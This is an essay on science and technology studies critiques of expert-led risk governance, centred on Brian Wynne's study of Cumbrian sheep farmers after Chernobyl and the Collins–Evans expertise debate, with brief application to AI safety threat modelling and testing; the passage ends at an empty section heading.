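# Science and technology studies critiques of expert-led risk governance and their application to AI safety

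## What do science and technology studies object to in expert-led risk governance?

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic study of how people make, trust and govern scientific knowledge and technology. It grew out of work by historians and sociologists, especially Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which encouraged scholars to treat scientific facts as products of scientists' collective work and not simply as reflections of nature. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *What is STS?*, the field now has two streams. One studies how science works internally, such as what makes a fact credible, and the other studies how societies control technology, including who should take part in decisions about it.

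The criticism of expert-led risk governance belongs mostly to that second stream and dates from the 1970s, when publics and governments were at odds over nuclear power. STS scholars have argued since then that when a society leaves technological risk to experts, it considers too few risks, misses things that affected people know, and settles political questions in technical language. AI safety, the research and policy community that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, relies heavily on experts, so the argument should be relevant to it.

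### The standard model

Critics in science and technology studies object to a division of labour in which experts measure the probability and size of a harm, officials decide what to do about it, and someone then informs the public.

The best-known written version is the Red Book, a 1983 report on toxic chemicals by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science. The Red Book divides the work into risk assessment, which establishes what a substance does to people's health, and risk management, which weighs the options for dealing with it in light of cost, engineering and politics. Assessment has four steps. Assessors ask whether the chemical causes the disease (hazard identification), how the chance of disease rises with the dose (dose-response assessment), and how much of the chemical people take in (exposure assessment). They then combine the last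 two results into an estimate of how many people will fall ill, and say how uncertain it is (risk characterization).

Much of the world still governs risk this way. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Food safety risk analysis* sets out almost the same four steps for national regulators and keeps management distinct from assessment. It adds a third component, risk communication, which it defines as an interactive exchange that includes consumers and industry. So the crude picture, in which the public only hears the result, is out of date, at least in formal guidance.

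One attraction of the model is that keeping scientists at a distance from the decision makes it harder for officials to distort the risk data. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compared such data to a captured spy, who will tell you anything if you torture him long enough, in a speech at Princeton titled *Risk in a Free Society* (Ruckelshaus, 1984). He said that many laws force an agency to act once scientists find a risk, and that when acting would be ruinously expensive, the official in charge will want someone to "reinterpret" the data.

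His second reason was that thousands of substances are toxic to animals and no agency can work on all of them, so agencies need a way to identify the worst. Public alarm is a poor guide. People fear flying but not driving, and some fight a waste site in their neighbourhood while others live calmly below a high dam on an earthquake fault. Anyone who wants to replace the standard model has to explain how else agencies would identify the worst risks.

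The model's designers knew that it did not fully separate science from policy. The National Academies committee wrote that assessors constantly have to choose between scientifically plausible methods where data run out, and that these choices can involve policy as well as science. It asked agencies to keep assessment and management clearly distinct in their thinking, but advised against moving the assessors into a separate organization. Ruckelshaus, who had set out to separate the two at the EPA, reported that values he had hoped to confine to management kept appearing in the assessments. STS critics were therefore not the first to notice the problem, but they differ from Ruckelshaus on how deep it goes.

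### Three objections

Brian Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff will come up repeatedly. Wynne, of Lancaster University in England, has spent his career studying how people outside science respond to experts. *Strife of Brian* (Antonsen and Nilsen, 2013) introduces him as a pioneer of the field. His best-known study is of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Jasanoff, who trained in law, holds a chair in STS at Harvard and founded its STS programme. Her book *The Fifth Branch* (1990) is about the scientists who advise US regulators. She later coined "technologies of humility" for methods of judging technology that start by acknowledging the limits of prediction.

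**Expert framing determines what counts as a risk.** Framing is the choice, often unstated, of what a problem is about and which questions it includes. For example, Ruckelshaus noted that people accept far greater risks from driving than from breathing exhaust fumes. One difference is that people choose to drive, whereas the fumes are imposed on them. An analyst who counts only deaths leaves this out, so people's attitudes look inconsistent.

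Nuclear power is the case STS scholars usually have in mind. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, Wynne (2006) says that experts defined the risk as human deaths from the radiation that plants routinely discharge. That definition leaves out non-fatal illness, uranium mining, very long-lived waste, nuclear weapons, civil liberties and how many more plants would follow. Someone worried about plutonium would get an answer about discharges that was quite possibly correct but didn't address their concern.

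Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, objects that hardly any government has a systematic way to revise the frame of a risk analysis. Toxicologists, for instance, have become ever better at testing chemicals one at a time, but people live among many chemicals at once. Better single-chemical tests will never show what the mixture does. Jasanoff does not really dispute that every analysis leaves things out, or that a frame wide enough to hold everything would produce no estimates. She also writes that people will almost inevitably disagree about the frame when facts are uncertain.

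Even the word "risk" can narrow what gets considered. Strictly, it applies only when people know the possible outcomes and can calculate the odds. Leach, Scoones and Wynne, in *Science, citizenship and globalization*, argue that official bodies often use it when nobody can calculate the odds (uncertainty) or nobody knows what the outcomes might be (ignorance).

**A model built in one setting can fail in another.** A solvent with toxic vapour may be fairly harmless outdoors but dangerous in a small, badly ventilated room. This example comes from *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, so again risk assessors know about the problem. They go wrong when they don't realize that the setting has changed. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* traces a badly wrong official forecast about radioactive sheep to a model of clay soils that scientists had applied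 to acid peat.

STS scholars argue that people who know the place are often better positioned than experts to see the mismatch, and that experts have no routine for listening to them. This is a stronger claim than that experts make ordinary errors which more science will fix, and no competent scientist would deny that such errors can happen. STS scholars also doubt that institutions learn the right lesson afterwards. Jasanoff's example is Bhopal, the Indian city where a US-designed chemical plant leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. She writes that the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and risk communication, but nobody developed new methods for judging the risk of moving a technology from one industrial culture into a very different one.

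**Value judgments pass as technical findings.** A scientific estimate can leave a lot of room for judgment. Ruckelshaus cited a National Academies report on how many Americans would get bladder cancer over 70 years from a daily dose of 120 milligrams of the sweetener saccharin. The estimates ranged from 0.22 to 1,144,000 people, roughly a five-million-fold difference.

Much of the spread in such estimates comes from the dose-response step. Experimenters give animals very large doses to see any effect, then have to guess the shape of the curve at the small doses people encounter. Several mathematical curves fit the animal data about equally well but diverge at the low doses regulators need to assess. Officials can't act on a range like the one for saccharin, so somebody has to choose which curve to use.

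The EPA usually used a plausible upper bound as its risk estimate. This is sensible, but it reflects a judgment about whether a needless ban or a missed poison is worse, which no experiment can settle. An official who receives only a single figure cannot see that judgment. As Jasanoff puts it, "Claims of objectivity hide the exercise of judgment." Adding up victims also hides a judgment. Two hundred extra cancers across a whole country and two hundred in one county of 3,000 people give the same total, but anyone who treats them as equally bad has taken a position on fairness, whether or not they meant to.

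Ruckelshaus told his audience that "experts have values too," so he and STS scholars disagree here mostly about the remedy. He wanted agencies to publish their assumptions and the whole range of their estimates, then make the decisions themselves. Jasanoff wants the values to be open to public debate.

### The deficit model

STS scholars use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge. If the experts have measured the risk correctly, this is the easiest way to explain why the public still objects.

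Wynne dates the first explicit statements of this view to the nuclear disputes of the 1970s. Scientists began to distinguish the "real" risks known to experts from the "perceived" risks that frightened everyone else, and they complained that people feared routine emissions from power plants more than cycling or driving, which were more dangerous. The same reasoning reappeared in the 1990s over genetically modified (GM) food. Pollsters found that more than 30% of Europeans appeared to think that only GM tomatoes contain genes, which made it easy to attribute opposition to GM food to ignorance of biology and to propose education as the remedy.

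Wynne accepted that everyone, scientists included, has gaps in their scientific knowledge. He rejected the model's inference that people oppose GM crops because they don't know much genetics. A person can know exactly what a gene is and still object to what a company plans to do with it. If the dispute is about whether to commit to a technology, and on whose terms, teaching people biology does not address it. He also thought that people who cannot check a scientific claim for themselves will judge the institution behind it by its record, and that they are right to do so.

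Wynne also argues that the deficit model has persisted. In 2000 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK parliament, officially abandoned it and called for dialogue with the public. Wynne found that institutions then said instead that the public lacked trust, did not understand that science cannot promise zero risk, or had not heard about the benefits. They were still blaming the public, and did not have to ask whether they had earned its mistrust.

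Some of this history is open to challenge. Critics often cite a 1985 report on public understanding of science from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy. Wynne took it as a sign of scientists' anxiety about a public that could not or would not take in the "correct" message. Nerlich (2017) went back to the early texts and found no talk of dialogue in 1985, but no denigration of the public either. If that reading is right, critics have applied the label to some people who did not deserve it, though they would still be right that not knowing is different from not agreeing.

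Explaining risks to the public also sometimes helps. Ruckelshaus described a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington, that employed about 600 people and put arsenic into the air. It seemed that only closing the plant might reduce the cancer risk to a level the public would accept. The EPA held workshops to present its view of the facts, and by his account residents came away understanding the decision better. People wore buttons reading "BOTH", meaning jobs and health, and local groups proposed ways to reduce the danger while keeping the plant open. This is an administrator's report on his own agency, and he made clear that he would listen to residents without promising to do what they asked. Still, the case suggests that the public can both learn from experts and contribute useful ideas.

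### Is science just opinion, then?

Neither Wynne nor Jasanoff holds that a community could just as well have accepted anything else as fact, though Jasanoff's phrasing can suggest it. In the Social Science Bites podcast episode *Sheila Jasanoff on Science and Technology Studies* (2022), she recalled the nerve it took in the 1970s to study truth "as if it was a social production". She meant that scholars can investigate how a community comes to accept something as a fact.

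Jasanoff's other work suggests that she is not a sceptic about facts. In *Back from the Brink* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), she asked how a modern nation can protect its citizens if it disavows its own capacity to produce public facts. In *No Funeral Bells*, Jasanoff and Simmet want governments to explain who generated the facts they rely on and in response to whose concerns, in order to restore truth to its place in democracy. She would also leave some matters to specialists. When Farrar (2026) asked her whom people should trust, in *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, she answered that for a new subatomic particle it may be enough if a small scientific community satisfies itself, but that people may reasonably ask for more lay involvement in something like preventing infectious disease. She offers her technologies of humility as a complement to expert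 prediction.

In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, Wynne (2008) readily accepts that scientists have the advantage on technical questions within their training. He disagrees with them about who should decide which questions are worth asking.

### AI safety and its specialists

AI safety covers possible harms ranging from criminals using AI to build weapons to humans losing control of AI. Much of the work happens at the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where safety teams test new models and design safeguards for them. Some governments run their own testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Many university researchers also work on AI safety, as do non-profits such as METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own.

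What these people test for depends on their threat models. A threat model is a specific account of who or what could cause which harm, and how. For example, a person with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot for step-by-step help and end up able to make a dangerous virus. Testers can use that account to design an experiment, such as comparing how far novices get with and without the chatbot, and the company can use it to decide which requests its model should refuse. Threat modeling is close to what the Red Book calls hazard identification. It comes first, so testers are unlikely to test for a harm that appears in nobody's threat model.

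AI safety relies heavily on specialists for fairly practical reasons. Testing a model thoroughly takes technical skill, a lot of computing power and access that only the developer can grant. Testers keep some results secret because a detailed account of how a model helped with a virus would help an attacker. The worst harms that the field worries about have not happened, so there are no casualty figures. Toxicologists can use animal studies, but estimates of these harms rely on experiments with current models and arguments about future ones.

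Unlike in the textbook version, the assessor and the manager of AI risk often work for the same firm, because the company that builds a model usually writes the threat models, runs many of the tests and decides whether to release it. This arrangement predates AI companies. Jasanoff pointed out in 2003 that governments frequently leave safety studies to the producers, and that regulators learned how little they knew about the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals only after accidents had exposed people to them.

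## What did the Cumbrian sheep farmers know that the scientists did not?

Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, a county in north-west England, is the classic evidence that people who know a place can see things that experts miss. The farmers graze their flocks on open hills called fells. Nearly all their income comes from lambs, which they have to sell in late summer and autumn before the sparse grass in the valleys runs out. In June 1986 the government stopped them from selling, based on a scientific forecast that the problem would be over in three weeks, but the restrictions lasted 26 years on a few farms.

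### From three weeks to 26 years

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. In the first week of May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the air and onto upland Britain. *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (Waldman, 2026) quotes the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, telling Parliament on 6 May that the cloud posed no risk to health in the UK, and on 13 May that people could regard the incident as over by the end of that week. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that, also on 13 May, the agriculture ministry found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the official limit of 1,000 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second).

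On 20 June the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for 21 days. He told Parliament that levels would fall before the lambs went to market (Hansard, 1986). Farmers could cope with a three-week ban because few hill lambs are ready to sell before late August. But on 24 July the government made the ban indefinite.

Wynne reports that over 4,000 farms were restricted across Britain. The Cumbrian zone initially covered about 500 of them, but officials cut it to a crescent of 150 within three months. His national figure looks low, since Wearne (2012), in *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls*, a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, counts 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep across the UK. By March 2012 only 327 farms in north Wales and eight in Cumbria were still restricted, and the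 agency lifted the last controls on 1 June that year.

From August 1986 farmers could sell sheep that were over the caesium limit if they first marked them with indelible paint. Buyers could not slaughter a marked sheep until its caesium had fallen. The price of marked sheep collapsed, and many lowland farmers bought them cheaply, kept them on clean grass and resold them at a large profit. Hill farmers who kept their sheep had to buy feed or watch them go hungry. The scientists still expected levels to fall soon and advised them to wait. Farmers who followed this advice lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

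### Why the forecast failed

The forecast combined a fact about sheep with an assumption about soil. Sheep get rid of caesium fairly quickly. Wynne (2004), in *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?*, the Spanish translation of a later chapter on the case, gives 20 days as the time for the amount in a sheep's body to halve, and Nisbet gives 12 days for lambs. On either figure, a lamb at 1,500 becquerels that ate no more caesium would drop below the limit in less than a fortnight, so three weeks looked generous. (Waldman places the 20-day half-life in the soil, which is a slip. Caesium-137 itself has a half-life of about 30 years.)

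Lambs would stop eating caesium only if the new grass was clean. Scientists expected rain to wash the caesium off the leaves and into the ground, where it would stay. This happens in alkaline clay soils, because caesium binds chemically to the clay and roots can't take it up. An animal on that land gets one dose and then recovers. But the fells are acid peat, in which caesium remains mobile. Roots draw it up into the grass, and lambs that eat the grass are contaminated again. Researchers had studied caesium in peat, but they had looked at how deep it washed down and how the soil eroded, not whether plants could still absorb it.

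Howard and Beresford (1989), in *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem*, tracked radiocaesium on a farm in west Cumbria from July 1986. Levels in the sheep fell when they came down to the enclosed pastures and rose when they returned to the open fell. Ewes on the fell had higher levels in summer 1987 than in autumn 1986, even though the vegetation there had become less contaminated.

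By 1988 the government had learned that findings from one type of soil may not apply to another. In a written answer in Hansard (1988), it rejected a landowners' association's claim because the claim rested on a study of American silt loam, where conditions were different from those in British upland peat.

Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government at the time, but that a physicist's way of thinking dominated the official advice. They said this afterwards, and Wynne calls the question of who knew what extremely complex. If they were right, the government could have avoided its error by asking ecologists.

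### What the farmers knew

Wynne's evidence comes from more than 50 one- to two-hour interviews with farmers, farmers' wives, ministry officials, scientists and others. Peter and Jean Williams conducted most of them, and Wynne joined for about a dozen. The project ran from 1987 to 1989, when everyone already knew that the forecast had failed, so the interviews are good evidence of how farmers explained their distrust but weaker evidence of what they had expected in June 1986.

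The farmers clearly knew how to run a hill farm. Officials advised them to keep lambs for longer on the valley pastures, where there was less caesium. The chemistry was sound, and Howard and Beresford's measurements support it. But there was very little valley grass, and one farmer said that a whole flock would leave it "reduced to a desert in days". The timing of sales also mattered. Selling the first twenty lambs leaves more grass for the next twenty, which then fatten faster, while keeping them all harms the following year's lambs as well. Farmers complained that they could not get the ministry to understand this. One farmer recalled an official who expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep were eating bought-in feed such as straw, but the farmer had never heard of sheep eating straw.

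The farmers also knew where on the open fells their sheep grazed. Contamination varied over short distances, so this knowledge could have helped explain why some sheep had more caesium than others. According to Wynne, the scientists tested sheep without taking it into account.

Once scientists started working on their land, the farmers learned how rough some of the measurements were. A tester had to hold a radiation counter against the backside of a live sheep while it jumped about. One farmer recalled a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, but only three failed when the tester measured them again. Official statements gave no indication that the measurements were this imprecise.

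The officials knew more about hill farming than some of the interviews suggest. On the day of the ban, an MP asked why the government had not told farmers to bring livestock indoors while the radioactive rain was falling, as Denmark and the Netherlands had. Jopling replied that mountain farms had no buildings to put the sheep in. The government also said in 1988 that it had drawn up the marking scheme and the compensation in full consultation with the farmers' unions. That may well be true, but agreeing payments with a union would not necessarily help a scientist plan an experiment on a hillside.

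### The bentonite trial

Wynne describes an experiment to test whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, would keep caesium out of the sheep. Scientists fenced off plots on the fellside, treated them with different amounts of bentonite, left some land untreated for comparison and tested the sheep at intervals. The farmers objected that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. In Wynne's account, the scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given.

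The published results complicate this account. Beresford, Lamb and colleagues (1989) report in *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* that caesium in the sheep's tissues fell at both levels of treatment. Ewes on the repeatedly treated pasture ate 39% less and lost 18% of their body weight. So some sheep did lose condition, as the farmers had predicted, but the loss was associated with the heavier treatment. If the untreated ewes were also fenced in, as Wynne's description implies, fencing can't be the whole explanation. Wynne knew of these results and complained in a note that the researchers had overlooked the possible effect of the fences.

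It is also unclear whether the scientists heard the warning. In the 1992 paper, the scientists ignore the farmers' criticism, but in the later chapter the farmers make the point among themselves. The valley grass is a safer example of what the farmers knew, since nobody seems to dispute it.

### Windscale and trust

The farmers had already lived through a nuclear accident. At the time of Wynne's study, the Sellafield complex on the Cumbrian coast reprocessed spent nuclear fuel and employed about 5,000 people. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale and made plutonium for weapons, one of its reactors caught fire and burned for days, spreading iodine and caesium over much of the land that Chernobyl later contaminated. Farmers near the site had to pour away their milk for weeks. The authorities kept much about the fire secret, and the fuller extent of the cover-up came out only after 1987.

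When officials shrank the restricted zone in 1986, the crescent that remained lay close to Sellafield, and many farmers concluded that the caesium had come from there. Scientists answered by citing the ratio of two forms of caesium, which they called a fingerprint. Nuclear fuel produces both caesium-134 and caesium-137, and because caesium-134 decays much faster, the proportion of caesium-137 rises as the material ages. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while older material from Sellafield typically had about ten times as much. Jopling told Parliament on 20 June that the ratio in the lambs pointed to Chernobyl and ruled out Sellafield.

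When Wynne's team asked sceptical farmers why they did not accept this, many talked about the 1957 fire. The interviewers only later realized that this answered their question. The farmers did not believe what the authorities said about the fallout because of how the authorities had treated them over the fire.

The farmers also asked the ministry for caesium readings from the fells before 1986, which would have tested the official account fairly. The ministry referred them first to readings taken after Chernobyl and then to earlier ones from the coast. Some farmers took this as a sign of a cover-up. Nisbet writes that nobody had taken measurements in the nearby uplands, so neglect is the likelier explanation. The neglect mattered because research on the fells after 1957 might have shown how long caesium stays available in peat.

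Scientists later acknowledged that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. Officials had therefore been wrong to rule out Sellafield, though farmers who blamed it for all the caesium were also wrong.

Wynne concludes that people's trust in a scientific claim depends on their relationships with those who make it and on their own sense of who they are. The farmers saw themselves as specialists, and experts who ignored their skills threatened that identity. But many also had relatives, friends and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and wanted to believe the plant was safe. They told interviewers in private that they suspected the plant, but refused to say so to journalists. One farmer compared the experts to a doctor whose odd treatment you don't question because you don't know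 enough to argue. Wynne warns that an attitude survey could easily have recorded such people as "don't knows", and that officials who mistake silence for trust will be surprised when it ends.

Much of the distrust has a simpler explanation. The same experts had said that there would be no effects and then that the ban would be short, and they had been wrong both times. Many farmers gave this as their reason. Wynne's account better explains why people kept their suspicions of Sellafield to themselves, and why they came to trust some scientists and not others. The ministry in London never recovered the farmers' trust, but researchers from the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, which had a laboratory in south Cumbria, became known for listening to farmers and admitting what they did not know. Nisbet adds that these scientists lived in the area and understood the difficulties of upland farming.

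### Did the farmers predict years of contamination?

Some retellings give the farmers a more impressive role. In *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, an abstract on what the case can teach people who govern AI, Waldman writes that the farmers "predicted years, if not a decade, of contamination" and were right. In the later essay he claims only that they warned government scientists that the three-week plan did not account for the unusual soil of the fells.

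Wynne's 1992 paper contains no such prediction. He reports that many farmers followed the official advice and waited, which they would hardly have done if they had expected the problem to last for years. Nisbet quotes a BBC interview with a Welsh farmer who had presumed that it would all be over in weeks or months. Waldman cites Wynne's later chapter for the warning about soil, but in that chapter Wynne, not the farmers, explains the problem with the soil, and he does so in hindsight. A farmer who thought the caesium had been there since 1957 had reason to doubt that it would soon be gone, but Wynne's account suggests that such suspicions began to spread only after the government had announced and then extended the ban.

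On the first day, 20 June, the opposition MP Brynmor John told Jopling in the Commons that he understood the contamination might "continue for many years". He was arguing about who should pay for testing, and Jopling did not address the point.

The embellishment changes the lesson. On Wynne's evidence, the government should have asked a soil ecologist how long the caesium would last, and asked the farmers what a ban would do to a hill farm and whether the advice was practical. If the farmers had made better forecasts than the physicists, the government should have asked them about the caesium too.

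Waldman's main argument, which doesn't depend on the prediction, is that officials relied on one kind of expert for a problem that needed several, and that those experts left out whatever they couldn't put a number on. He applies it to both Cumbria and the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, which dropped fallout on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. The bomb was about twice as powerful as its designers had predicted, and according to testimony he cites, the authorities went ahead despite notices of unfavourable winds. He accepts that physicists were necessary in both cases. The peat is a poor example of experts leaving out what they couldn't quantify, since a chemist can measure how much caesium a plant takes up, although nobody had done so on the right soil.

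### What one case can show

One case is enough to prove that people without scientific credentials can know things that official experts need and don't have, but not to show how often this happens. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* describes a research tradition built mostly on case studies, in which local knowledge has commonly fitted local conditions better than the expert account. But researchers choose their cases, and they would probably not have conducted 50 interviews in a valley where the official forecast came true. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of a book that seems to take Wynne's study as its model, makes a related complaint. It says the contributors interviewed local people after something had gone wrong, found them suspicious of experts, and so got results that were "hardly surprising".

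Cumbria was also a favourable case for local knowledge because families had worked the same hills for generations and saw the results of their grazing decisions every year. They had no comparable experience of caesium, and on that subject they did no better than anyone else. Scholars still disagree about whether to call the farmers experts, a question Collins and Evans consider when they re-examine the case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*.

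The later history gives some idea of what happens when experts do listen. In 1997 scientists from the National Radiological Protection Board, a public body, went to the farmers with alternatives to the testing scheme, such as improving the upland pasture or dosing sheep with Prussian blue, a compound that reduces the caesium they absorb from their food. Farmers and other groups rejected many of the ideas because they would harm protected land, cost too much or spoil the natural image of upland lamb. Nisbet, who co-wrote the study of these options, thinks the process worked well, and it probably did prevent some bad schemes, but the restrictions stayed in place for another 15 years.

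The controls ended after the Food Standards Agency reconsidered the limit. Wearne explains that the 1,000-becquerel limit was meant to hold down people's overall dose when many sheep were contaminated, and had never marked the point at which meat became unsafe to eat. The agency calculated that someone who ate a lot of lamb from the restricted farms would now receive at most about a fifth of the annual dose allowed to the public from sources such as nuclear sites. Some farmers, mostly in Wales, accepted that the meat was safe but still wanted to keep the controls because they were afraid shoppers would not believe it.

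## When does experience make someone an expert?

Collins and Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, agree that officials were wrong to ignore the Cumbrian farmers. But in their 2002 paper they argue that other STS scholars had drawn the wrong lesson from the case. In their view, the farmers deserved a hearing on technical questions because they were specialists without certificates, not because they were members of the public.

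### Experts without certificates

According to Collins and Evans, people in the 1950s and 1960s thought scientific training qualified someone to speak with authority, often on subjects outside their own field. From the 1970s, STS scholars corrected this by showing that people without credentials could contribute too. But in their view, these scholars also blurred the line between experts and everyone else, and so lost any way to say where participation in technical decisions should stop. Collins and Evans call this the problem of extension.

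Their solution is to count people with relevant experience as experts, whether or not they have a degree. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because a layperson is by definition not an expert, and because the phrase suggests that anybody might be an expert. They prefer to speak of "experience-based experts", who exist only in small groups. Their rule also excludes many scientists, who they say have no more authority than any other citizen on subjects outside their own specialism.

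Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two main kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough knowledge and skill to contribute to the work of a field. Interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work, without being able to do it oneself. The distinction comes from their own work as sociologists of science. A sociologist who studies physicists usually starts out knowing no physics and gradually learns to discuss it well enough to follow what is going on, but rarely does any physics.

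In Cumbria the farmers had contributory expertise in keeping sheep on the fells, and the scientists had it in their own subjects. Combining the two required only one side to learn the other's language, and Collins and Evans think it should have been the scientists. Failing that, the farmers could have used a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself.

Collins and Evans give the farmers too much credit in one respect. They say the farmers had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, because the nuclear site had been there since soon after the Second World War. But the farmers can't have learned much about how caesium moves from peat to sheep by living near the site, since apparently nobody had measured it on those fells. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) suggest more modestly that the scientists may have needed little more than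 information about how sheep behave and the economics of keeping them, which fits much better with what the farmers told Wynne.

### Where does expertise stop?

Experience alone doesn't make someone an expert. Collins and Evans note that a person can have enormous experience of lying in bed without learning to do anything that others couldn't do immediately. Drawing up an astrological chart takes skill, but they don't want astrologers advising governments. Their rough test is whether someone's knowledge is continuous with that of the scientists already working on the problem. A sheep farmer's knowledge meets this test for radiation ecology, unlike an astrologer's. Collins and Evans admit they have almost nothing else to say about how to decide which fields are relevant.

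Some unexpected people pass the test. Scientists have called on stage magicians to help investigate claims about telepathy and homeopathy, and one explanation is that magicians know more than scientists about how people cheat.

Collins and Evans also wanted cases in which the public should have had less say, because they thought a theory that always recommended more participation would look like politics. In one such case, in July 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said on television that anyone not convinced by this wouldn't be convinced by anything. Other experts noticed that the board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. The wheels could have made the impact worse, and the rails could have pierced the flask.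 Collins and Evans conclude that viewers didn't know enough to judge the test.

They are probably right about that, but the viewers were watching a demonstration that the board had staged to reassure them, not taking part in a decision. The case is therefore better evidence about publicity than about participation.

The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is a better example. In the late 1990s a British doctor, Andrew Wakefield, promoted the idea that the vaccine could cause autism. Some parents had seen the first signs of autism in their child shortly after the injection and were certain he was right. Although they knew their own children better than any scientist did, nobody can tell from one child whether a vaccine causes autism. Epidemiologists, who compare whole populations, found no detectable rise in autism in countries that had adopted MMR. *The Lancet* took 12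 years to retract Wakefield's paper. Enough parents refused the vaccine to cause repeated measles epidemics.

In *Virtual diversity revisited*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) write that Jasanoff and Wynne led STS colleagues in supporting these parents and have never publicly reconsidered. Their evidence about Jasanoff and Wynne is thin. According to Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop, Wynne said that the parents were asking "relevant questions" which others had unreasonably dismissed, but someone could believe that and still think the vaccine safe. The paper also quotes a later talk in which Jasanoff called the authority of expert institutions political, but the quoted passage doesn't mention vaccines.

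### Who decides which expertise is relevant?

*Seasick on the Third Wave?* (Wynne, 2003) and *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (Jasanoff, 2003) both reply to Collins and Evans. Wynne restated in 2008 that his question was who decides what a dispute is about, and complained that critics still took him to be asking how much expertise the public has. Nobody can pick the relevant experts until somebody has decided what the dispute is about. If the question about a nuclear power station is how likely it is to explode, the relevant experts are engineers, but if it is whether the country should commit itself to guarding nuclear waste for thousands of years, engineers are only some of the people worth asking.

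Wynne holds that this first step "is not a specialist issue" and that every citizen of a democracy may take part in it. He denies ever saying that every citizen is qualified to calculate the odds of an explosion. He also did not say that the public knows better than scientists, only that "publics know better than you think they do" and know some relevant things better than scientists do.

Jasanoff takes a similar view of expertise in *Technologies of Humility*, also published in 2003. She asks whether people must judge a technology's aims as well as assess its consequences. She argues that experts' usual predictive tools can't settle who should bear a risk or how a society should live with uncertainty. She also wants citizens to contribute their "knowledge and skills", so her case for participation rests on what they know and can do as well as on their rights.

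Collins and Evans (2003) responded to their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*, but their 2002 paper already contained part of the answer. It divides a technical decision into a political phase, where everyone with a stake has rights, and a technical phase, where only expertise counts. Wynne accuses them of reducing nuclear power to the question of whether it is safe. But in discussing genetically modified organisms and mad cow disease, they had written that scientists may not have been given questions that match the public's concerns, and that this is one reason the decision can't be left to certified specialists alone.

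A later paper in the same programme, *Expertise revisited II*, moves closer to Wynne's position. It introduces the term "target expertise" for the kinds of expertise a decision calls for, and accepts that these can depend on how people see the dispute. It then separates the political framing of a problem from its technical formulation.

Collins and Evans concede that framing affects which experts are relevant, but they and Wynne still disagree about whether anyone can keep the technical and political phases apart. Wynne thinks not, because many public concerns are about science itself, such as whether scientific institutions exaggerate how much they can predict and control. An official who treats those concerns as political and then asks the same institutions for the facts has not addressed them. Collins and Evans accept that separating expertise from politics may be impossible in practice,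 at least in local planning, though they find it easy enough in analysis. Their position seems about right. Whether bentonite reduces caesium in sheep is a technical question no matter who asks it, but somebody had to decide to study bentonite rather than the supply of valley grass.

### The AIDS activists

The best-known outsiders to gain a role in a science are the AIDS treatment activists whom the sociologist Steven Epstein studied in the 1990s. They objected to how researchers tested new drugs, especially to double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment. A patient with a fatal disease who joined such a trial might unknowingly be taking a dummy pill.

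According to Collins and colleagues, the activists learned enough about the science and its methods to propose workable alternatives to the trials they objected to. They found allies among medical researchers who also had doubts about how trials were run. Researchers changed how they designed and ran trials. Scientists whom the activists had initially opposed congratulated them, and some activists took official roles in medical research.

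According to Collins and colleagues, Epstein thinks political activism was crucial to the movement's success. They accept that protest may have made scientists pay attention, but doubt that the activists would have changed anything without learning the science. The case can't really settle this, because the same movement both protested and learned the science.

They compare the San Francisco case with South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki decided during the AIDS epidemic not to distribute antiretroviral drugs. He said that research showed the drugs to be unsafe and ineffective, but scientists who still held that view could no longer publish in regular journals. Mbeki had enough political power to change medical policy anyway, and many babies were born with HIV as a result. Learning the science got the San Francisco activists a more respectful hearing, and it also made the changes they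 asked for more likely to help patients.

Collins and Evans note the complaint that scientists accepted the activists only once they had taken on the manner, and perhaps the opinions, of scientists. The activists were also well educated, and a patient with less schooling or less time would have had to trust them to pass on what other patients wanted. The activists needed to understand trial design to propose an alternative, but people can argue without that knowledge that a dying person shouldn't have to risk getting a placebo.

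### Making scientists do the learning

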